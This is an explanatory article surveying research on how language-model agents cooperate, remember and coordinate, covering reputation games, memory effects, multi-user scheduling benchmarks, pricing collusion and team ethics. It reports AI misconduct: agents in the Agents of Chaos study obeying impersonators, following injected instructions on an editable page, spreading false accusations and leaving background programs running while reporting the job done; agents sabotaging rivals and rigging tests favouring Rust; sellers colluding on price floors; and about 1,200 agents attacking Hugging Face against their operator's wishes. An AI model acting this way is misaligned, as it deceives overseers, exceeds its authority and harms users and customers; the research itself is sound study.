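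Gossip matters much more when agents never meet the same partner again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a donor can give up $c$ to provide its partner with a larger benefit $b$. No pair meets twice, so the partner can't return the favour. Cooperation is possible if everyone can learn how donors behaved and $d$ is at least $c/b$. This is the earlier condition with $T = b$, $R = b-c$ and $P = 0$.

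Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and the other two donated 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could gossip by posting public comments about donors, all eight donated between 60% and 100% of the time. The models trained to reason seemed to follow the incentives. They never donated without gossip, mostly refused when the game had a known end, and generally donated more when future rewards counted for more. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning simply makes models selfish.

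Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to donate, and the others gave it less and less. In another test, two cheats praised each other and spread lies about everyone else, but with most models the honest agents still earned more. The agents could compare the gossip with their own experience. These tests leave out the problem of easily replaced identities, though, because a cheat that everyone avoided couldn't return under a new name.

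Records of past actions don't always help this much. In *CoopEval*, showing agents their new partners' past actions did much less for cooperation than letting them keep the same partners.

### When a longer record makes agents less cooperative

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer memory often hurts cooperation, even though the repeated-game condition suggests that it shouldn't if a short memory is enough. They had copies of seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and let the agents see between 0 and 80 past rounds. They told the agents to maximise their long-term reward and said that another round was very likely, for example with a 99% chance.

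Agents that saw no past rounds hardly cooperated in two of the games. Seeing two rounds greatly increased cooperation for most models. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as agents saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time regardless of how many rounds they saw. The exact count is uncertain because the paper describes Mistral-7B in the prisoner's dilemma as consistently cooperative in one place and as declining in cooperation in another.

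Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that an agent with a long record continues to see both. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing them. Replacing the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation largely restored cooperation, which supports this explanation and means that prompt length was not the main problem. Removing the instruction to reason step by step also often reduced the decline in cooperation.

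Training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points when it saw 80 rounds, even in games it hadn't trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

In another experiment, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, 2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a map, where they could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Agents with no memory cooperated 90% of the time. The rate fell to 26% when agents remembered their last interaction with each neighbour, and to 8% when they remembered the last three. The agents without memory could still see what their neighbours were currently doing, so they had some of the information that makes cooperation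 possible.

Accidents may explain part of the decline. The software reversed each agent's choice 3% of the time. If an agent has ten neighbours that all choose to cooperate, there is a 26% chance that their latest moves include an accidental defection, and a 60% chance that each neighbour's last three moves, taken together, include one. Agents that treat every defection as a betrayal will therefore find more betrayals in a longer record. The agents' assigned personalities also mattered. Without them, memory still had an effect, but cooperation broadly survived.

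Ren and colleagues may have got such different results because of how their agents stored the past. Their agents kept revising an overall judgement of each partner, so a single defection didn't necessarily outweigh many good meetings. Liu's and Hishiki's agents reread individual moves. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but it would be easy to test by giving the same agents either a partner's full record or a running assessment.

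### Old notes and shared mistakes

Most persistent agents use their memory for work, where the danger is acting on a record that is out of date or was never true. Ding and colleagues give several examples. A saved login can still work long after the user meant to withdraw it. An old summary can override new evidence because the search ranks it higher. A summary can also lose the exact date or reference number that a later task needs.

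The rowing club's outdated note about the eights would have been safer if the orchestrator had recorded who said it, when and why, and when to check it again. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, researchers paid more attention to storing and finding information than to controlling its use, correcting it or deleting it.

When agents share memory, one may treat another's guess as fact. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes how one agent's faulty output enters a second agent's prompt as established truth, and a third agent then builds on the second's conclusion. The article promotes a database company's products and offers no measurements of this effect. It also blames inconsistent shared information for all the failures that MAST labels as misalignment between agents, although many had other causes.

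Its warning about simultaneous changes is sound, though. Suppose the club's shared file lists 12 boats. One agent reads it, adds two new boats and writes 14. Another agent that also read 12 removes a damaged boat and writes 11. If the second agent saves last, the file lists 11 boats when the club has 13, and nothing in it shows the error. A database can prevent this by rejecting an update if the number has changed since the agent read it, but that check won't catch a count that was wrong to begin with.

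### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when agents with lasting memory deal with many people. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers looked for weaknesses in six agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail, as well as several attacks that failed.

The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One researcher complained to an agent named Ash about a lost email, said he was running out of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash gave him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

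The researcher was able to impersonate Ash's owner because Ash remembered too little. He first changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where Ash already distrusted him, but Ash noticed that the account was the same and refused. He then opened a private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted him as its owner.

Another attack worked because Ash's memory held a link to a web page that someone else could edit. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group on that page and save the link. He then added "holidays" on which Ash had to follow special instructions. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher changed the wording until it complied. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which could have spread the researcher's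 influence.

False reputations spread just as easily. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher again posed as Ash's owner and told it to warn everyone about a dangerous person. Ash emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list. Zhu and colleagues' agents could check gossip against their own dealings, but people who received Ash's warning had no such experience to check it against.

Some tasks continued after they had served their purpose. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done. Two agents that were told to reply to each other kept going for about an hour before stopping on their own. An alarmed owner had shut down one of the agents during an earlier conversation that also looked like an endless loop, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

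The agents also helped each other. In one test, an agent refused to broadcast hidden malicious instructions to other agents. In another, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it might not have survived into the next session.

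These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The researchers looked for single examples of failure, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let several people use the same agent. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently.

### Agents left running in public

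Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a much larger test. Science News reports that around 200,000 verified agents joined. Some seemed to have founded a religion and to be plotting escape from human control. But people later said they had written some of the most alarming posts themselves, and other agents had probably been told what to say by their owners. The security researcher Michael Riegler found that many agents had instructions to scam or hack others on the site.

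Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but it offers some evidence about whether they influence each other. The computer scientist Ming Li studied their interactions and found no consistent leaders. Votes and comments didn't affect what the agents did, and the agents didn't change over time. A reputation can't encourage good behaviour among agents that don't respond to what others think of them. Ren's and Zhu's agents did respond, but their prompts told them to consider reputations or gossip before they acted, while an agent on Moltbook may have been told only to post.

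Evan Ratliff's company of agents ran into a simpler problem. When he asked them about their weekend, several invented hiking trips. After he logged off, they kept planning a company outing in the wilderness until they had used up the $30 of credit he had bought. He then limited how many times each agent could speak in a meeting, but they often spent their turns complimenting each other.

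## What happens when the agents serve different people?

Evan Ratliff's agents wasted his money, but they all worked for him. When agents serve different people and share a budget, a calendar or a codebase, each can act sensibly for its own user and the group can still end up worse off than it would with a single agent.

Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios from four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's appointments, and group orders and bookings. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator with teams in which each user had their own agent. Agents could message each other in peer-to-peer teams but not in silent teams. They tested up to five models in each setting: Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Sol and Terra from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and Qwen3.8-max. They chose requests that current models can carry out for one user, so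 that a gap between team and coordinator would reflect coordination rather than skill. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench.

### One night's computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need a total of 288 million tokens overnight, but their shared budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 tests are for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar says his 40 routine checks can be cut if necessary, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday.

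Each job starts automatically and takes about 15 hours. If none are cancelled, the budget runs out after about five hours, when every job is about a third done. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's tests, spend most of the remaining budget on five of Viktor's runs, and cancel everything else. But no agent can achieve this by cancelling its own jobs. Even if Omar's and Rosa's agents cancelled all their jobs immediately, the budget would run out after about 12 hours with nothing finished, unless Viktor's agent also cancelled half its runs.

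Paliskara and colleagues scored each team by the value of the jobs it completed, as a share of the best achievable value. Over 25 scenarios with 4 to 16 users, peer-to-peer teams reached 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. With the same two models, coordinators reached 64% and 32%, and silent teams reached 7% and 2%. The coordinator beat the peer-to-peer team in all 22 scenarios that had usable Opus 5 results. With the other models, peer-to-peer teams won 3 to 7 of the 25 scenarios.

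The rules let any agent cancel anyone's job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes where this happened usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A coordinator also has to cancel some people's jobs, but it has heard from everyone and acts for everyone. The group score doesn't capture this difference, so users wouldn't always accept the outcome that scores higher.

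### Why most agents did nothing

In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of episodes with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent acted in the last third of the night.

Free-riding may explain some of this, since an agent that leaves its jobs running may benefit if the others cancel theirs, but it doesn't explain all of it. Acting took the agents no effort, so staying idle saved them none. When nobody set priorities, an idle agent's own user also lost, because that user's jobs ran out of tokens along with everyone else's. Free-riding also can't explain why an agent would keep Omar's checks running after he had said it could drop them.

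Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Teams did better with a lead, even one that could only advise, which is consistent with agents waiting for someone else to decide. However, the agents' users had told them to follow the lead, so their obedience doesn't show what they would have done without that instruction.

Idleness is probably only part of the reason larger teams scored lower. They also started later and used more tokens on jobs that never finished, and this waste had the strongest association with low scores. Teams of different sizes also worked on different scenarios, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

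### Putting somebody in charge

The lead in these tests was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight also beat their coordinators, but teams of sixteen didn't.

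The comparison favours the teams, though, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well. Technical errors also left gaps in the data, removing 121 of the 200 four-user episodes in which a Sonnet 5 lead with sole control ranked jobs by value.

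The merge queue shows that appointing a lead isn't enough. Four users each want a change merged before a software release, but every change has to pass automated checks on one or two shared machines. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the checks take 130 minutes and the agents have 105. Across all three, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%.

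| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with the last change dropped | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and team told the order of priority | 45% | 67% |
| The same, with the last change dropped | 95% | 96% |

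A lead without guidance made matters worse, while some teams that knew the priorities did very well without a lead. But the best plan was to merge the first three changes and leave out the fourth, so telling the agents to drop the last change practically gave them the answer. The coordinator never received the order of priority. The last four rows also come from only four or five episodes per model, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

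These remedies need somebody with the authority to set priorities. A release manager has that authority over a company's programmers, but often nobody has it over people from different organisations.

### Facts from two callers

In the fully booked clinic, an agent has to give a routine patient's slot to an urgent patient, then rebook the routine patient. An attempt counts as a success only if both patients get appointments and the urgent patient's is before the deadline.

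In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interfere with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the assembled version, he explains all this when he calls. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's routine test. Later that morning, his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions his antibiotic to a different agent. Somebody has to connect the two calls to realise that he needs a test that day.

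| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts greatly widened the gap between the team and the coordinator for Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models. It made little difference for Opus 5 and Qwen, whose teams were already well behind the coordinator. The researchers had selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, which somewhat favours the coordinator.

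Missing facts don't explain many of the Opus 5 teams' failures. In 57% of the cases where they missed a scattered patient, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact when it took its last action. It usually booked the patient on a later day, even though the clinic's rules allowed it to move a routine appointment instead. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested an alternative, such as a waiting list or the emergency department.

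Letting agents message each other didn't help either. On the same episodes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could talk and 81.0% when they couldn't. The silent agents could still share facts through the calendar and each other's patient notes.

The best remedy was to instruct agents to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on what they heard about other callers' relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams overtook their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions. The teams could therefore do the work, but they might not beat a coordinator given the same instructions.

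### Messages that arrive too late

In one group-order scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked the team not to spend its money on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. He would be happy with two side dishes if that lets the others eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90. Other scenarios, including trips and restaurant bookings, involve up to 16 people, and each has one such request.

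Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams (88% versus 44% with Opus 5, and 75% versus 37% with Sonnet 5). The main problem seems to have been timing. The harness delivered a message only after the recipient's current turn ended, so an agent could place the order while a colleague's message was waiting.

In 94% to 99% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, or that agent already had it from its own user. But the request was in the agent's prompt in only 47% to 67% of those orders. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the prompt included it, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. Requests arriving late therefore can't explain every failure. In most episodes, at least one agent also changed the order in a way that contradicted the request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for.

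Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes that had failed, with different rules for placing the order. The table shows how many reruns honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

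Many failures disappeared when the researchers tried again, so blocking orders while messages were unread added 28 to 32 points. A lead made no real difference, since a lead can also order too early.

Telling agents the rules worked less well than enforcing them. With written house rules, teams honoured the request in 58% of fresh episodes with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below their coordinators. One rule prohibited agents from changing another person's items without first getting approval from that person's agent. Yet over 90% of the changes that violated a request and affected someone else's items came before that person's agent had sent any message.

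### What a single coordinator has to decide

Giving everyone the same coordinator avoids many of these problems, but the coordinator then has to decide whose wishes count and who may know what. Yang and colleagues describe its task as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i U_i(a),$$

where $U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's priority. The coordinator must also obey rules about which users can overrule others and who may see private information.

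One study tested 26 models on three kinds of task: choosing between conflicting instructions, protecting confidential records, and scheduling meetings. Models followed instructions much less well when users disagreed, and privacy violations became more common as conversations went on. Some models also settled on a meeting before asking everyone for the necessary information.

The tests specified the priorities and permissions in advance. A real group would first have to agree on them, and some users might not want a coordinator to see their private information. The group may then have to accept a weaker result from separate agents to keep that information private.

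### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In most of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, a reasonable compromise existed, but Anthropic tested a case in which the agents' instructions were incompatible. In each four-hour episode, it told three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

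Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own programs and shut each other out of the shared machine. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

- by force, when one agent locked out the others
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a resolution

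Some conflicts were still unresolved at the end of the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unresolved. Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked out the others before agreeing to a truce, so not all of these episodes were peaceful. Anthropic notes that more capable agents can also use force faster.

Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the others stopped following their own users' instructions.

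At most one user could get what they asked for, so conceding was not in itself a failure. But the losing agents gave up their users' claims in a contest the users never agreed to. Agents that asked a human left the decision to someone who might have the authority to make it. The agents could also lock each other out of the machine, so ordinary access restrictions could have prevented the most forceful outcomes without making the agents any more cooperative.

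### Markets of agents

People who have no common boss often coordinate through prices. A café that sells out every day can charge more or offer higher wages, and customers and workers can respond without knowing anything else about its business.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The best models achieved nearly the greatest possible benefit when searches worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. If real agents chose this way, businesses would have more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

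Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and the software tracked every rupee. Some runs had few tourists, and others had 12 times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busier runs, where about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much.

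Yet total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and agents changed about 0.3% of the prices on the town's menus in either case. Wages fell from 90% of business revenue to 20%. Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. Twenty agents each received 5,000 rupees, and 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of it. They spent 3% to 4% of the extra money, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%.

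This is weak evidence that agents can't run a market. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, and Regmi and colleagues say the simulation made prices sticky partly by design. They didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that prices in simulated societies of language models rarely come from balancing supply and demand.

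Between 94% and 97% of the town agents' invitations to talk to each other also failed, most often because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, and the agents kept sending them anyway. Replacing the model changed every outcome the researchers measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison used only six matched pairs of runs. The ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed after two weeks but had changed noticeably in the only run that lasted 26 weeks, so a short test can make a slow market look like one that doesn't work.

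### Good bargains that private information blocks

Even agents that bargained perfectly would miss some worthwhile deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not to the other, when it isn't certain in advance that a trade would benefit both. If either can walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain.

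Suppose one rowing club's agent is trying to sell a used boat to another club's agent. Each agent knows what the boat is worth to its own club, but knows only that its value to the other club is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Both submit sealed prices, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

Honest prices would produce every worthwhile trade, but each agent can get a better deal by exaggerating. If the boat is worth $c$ to the seller and $v$ to the buyer, there is an equilibrium in which they submit

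$$\text{asking price} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + 250, \qquad \text{offer} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + 83.$$

If the boat is worth $500 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the seller asks for $583 and the buyer offers $483. They don't trade, although a sale would have created $100 of value. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the boat is worth at least $250 more to the buyer. Half of all such pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs trade. Because the missed trades are the least valuable ones, the clubs still get 84% of the possible gain on average, and no other procedure can do better in this example.

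A coordinator that relies on what users say about their needs could have a similar problem. Rosa truthfully said that her computing job could wait until Friday, so a good plan would drop it. If the same researchers shared the budget every night, she might learn to call everything urgent. In Paliskara and colleagues' scenario, the users' opening messages were candid, so the coordinator didn't have to work out who was exaggerating.

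More intelligent agents wouldn't remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain as well as possible. The theorem would no longer apply if an outsider subsidised the trade, or if each side could prove what the item was worth to it. An agent might be able to prove this by sharing its user's records, but only if the user agreed and the other side could check them.

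## Can agents coordinate well against the interests of the people they serve?

Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Sellers that know each other's costs can reach a deal more easily, but the deal that benefits them most may be to overcharge their customers. Agents that coordinate well can therefore harm outsiders, and sometimes the people they are supposed to serve.

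### Why competition should push prices down

In Bertrand competition, sellers offer identical goods and every buyer chooses the lowest price. Suppose two rowing clubs' agents rent out the same kind of boat, each rental costs the club $10, and 100 visitors would each pay up to $20. If both agents charge $20, each club rents out 50 boats and makes a $500 profit. If one agent cuts its price to $19, its club gets all 100 customers and makes $900, while the other club makes nothing. The other agent then does better by charging $18, and the undercutting continues until the price is about $10 and neither club makes a profit.

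This changes if the agents meet repeatedly. Suppose $n$ sellers share the market equally at the high price, and any price cut starts a price war that never ends. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets nearly the whole market's profit once and nothing afterwards. In the condition for cooperation with a repeat partner, $d \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$, we can set $T = 1$, $R = 1/n$ and $P = 0$. The high price can therefore last if the chance of another round satisfies

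$$d \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Two sellers need a chance of at least 50%, three need 67%, and eight need 87.5%. They don't have to exchange messages, as long as each can see the others' prices and expects the other sellers to respond to a price cut.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Economists studied this risk before anyone used language models to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an influential experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which simulated sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for learning which actions bring the highest reward. The sellers learned to cut their prices when a rival did, then slowly raise them again.

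They needed about a million steps to learn this. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) contrasts this with a fuel market studied by Assad and colleagues, where prices changed about once an hour. At that rate, a million steps would take 114 years. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough didn't collude at all.

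*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that Assad and colleagues found that prices rose in real markets with two firms when both used pricing algorithms. But higher prices alone don't show what the algorithms had learned.

### Sellers that run on language models

A language model can set prices without a million rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales. It was told to maximise long-term profit, but was told nothing about cooperation or whether its competitor was a computer. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, and newer tests with GPT-5.2 gave the same result.

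Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. With a prompt that repeated the instruction to focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. With a prompt that included a reminder that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with passages from other runs that advised against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was one cause of higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

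Agents coordinated more explicitly in an Anthropic experiment that had three to eight sellers, depending on the run, competing on price in a Bertrand game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and sought its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on price floors, the lowest prices that any of them would charge. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

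The agreed floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price under perfect competition, where price equals cost. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far above 10 the prices were.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares prices with cost in a market for identical goods. With conventional learning algorithms, 25 of 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Language models could keep prices well above it, depending on their set-up. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading an unsummarised record of recent rounds that included their rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that read only summaries of their own profits, and updated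 a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Because these set-ups differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other stayed just below it and took most of the customers. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some of them back. Prices kept moving but remained above cost, so a regulator looking only for identical or steady prices could miss the problem.

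Removing the private channel may also make high prices harder to prosecute. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have relied on some form of agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns that a price above the competitive level is not always collusion, which requires the behaviour of several firms together to keep the price up.

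These agents did what the sellers wanted, so making them more loyal to the sellers wouldn't help customers, but changing what is profitable might. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated part of the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a smaller rise in prices. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that set prices at random had the strongest effect.

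### Teams that achieve more and behave worse

An agent can also contribute to harm by doing a small part of a job without considering what the whole job is for. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents and teams of agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal. The researchers based these tasks on US enforcement cases against practices such as discriminatory lending. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns wrote the proposal together by email. The other two tasks required software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, from a dataset in which misinformation tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction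 to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Each solution received a business score and an ethics score. For the software, the scores measured results such as article views and the share of sepsis cases missed. For the proposals, language models gave both scores, basing the ethics score on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics.

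In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, including low-income households and some minority communities that often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer terms and financial education instead. A team of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. The single agent scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

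Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to divided roles. Agents with broad responsibilities raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches usually just did their part. Some agents also ignored emailed objections and then stopped writing to the senders, so the proposal could go ahead without the agents most likely to stop it. This explanation comes from reading the agents' records, though, and the study didn't test what would happen if every agent had to answer each objection.

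Some of the teams' apparent success was accidental. In one news run, one agent on a team wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommended articles, compared with 20% of the lone agent's, and the team's selection got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million. The researchers had made misinformation more popular, so this coordination failure raised the business score without any agent having to choose views over accuracy.

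Part of the trade-off also came from the scoring. The business grader marked down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so refusing a harmful request meant a low business score and a high ethics score. But refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks. When people rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave lone agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters weren't experts in ethics.

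The gap was much smaller on most tasks with the newer Opus 4.5. This table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than lone agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Intensive care | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

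Where the ethics gap nearly closed, most of the business advantage disappeared too. This suggests the older teams scored well largely because they accepted harmful plans, not because they worked together better. On the news task, both lone agents and teams were more careful with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them didn't shrink.

The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap, but that doesn't mean their teams are safer. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed because agents didn't send emails in the right format. All five models in the study are from 2025, so it can't show how large the gap is for current models.

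### Hundreds of agents working together

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked against the wishes of the company running them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent took a central role in assigning work, and others passed its assignments on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed shared rules for who owned a resource and how to call a halt or veto a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead, and another complained that somebody had changed shared work despite its request to wait.

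The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' message board from July 7 to 13. There was too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

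Even with that caution, hundreds of agents organised themselves in this incident, while the much smaller teams studied by Paliskara and colleagues stalled over a shared computing budget. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, which may explain part of the difference. But the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Paliskara and colleagues also tested, so a model that stalls in one setting can evidently take part in a large joint effort in another. The Sol agents may have mostly followed the others, though.

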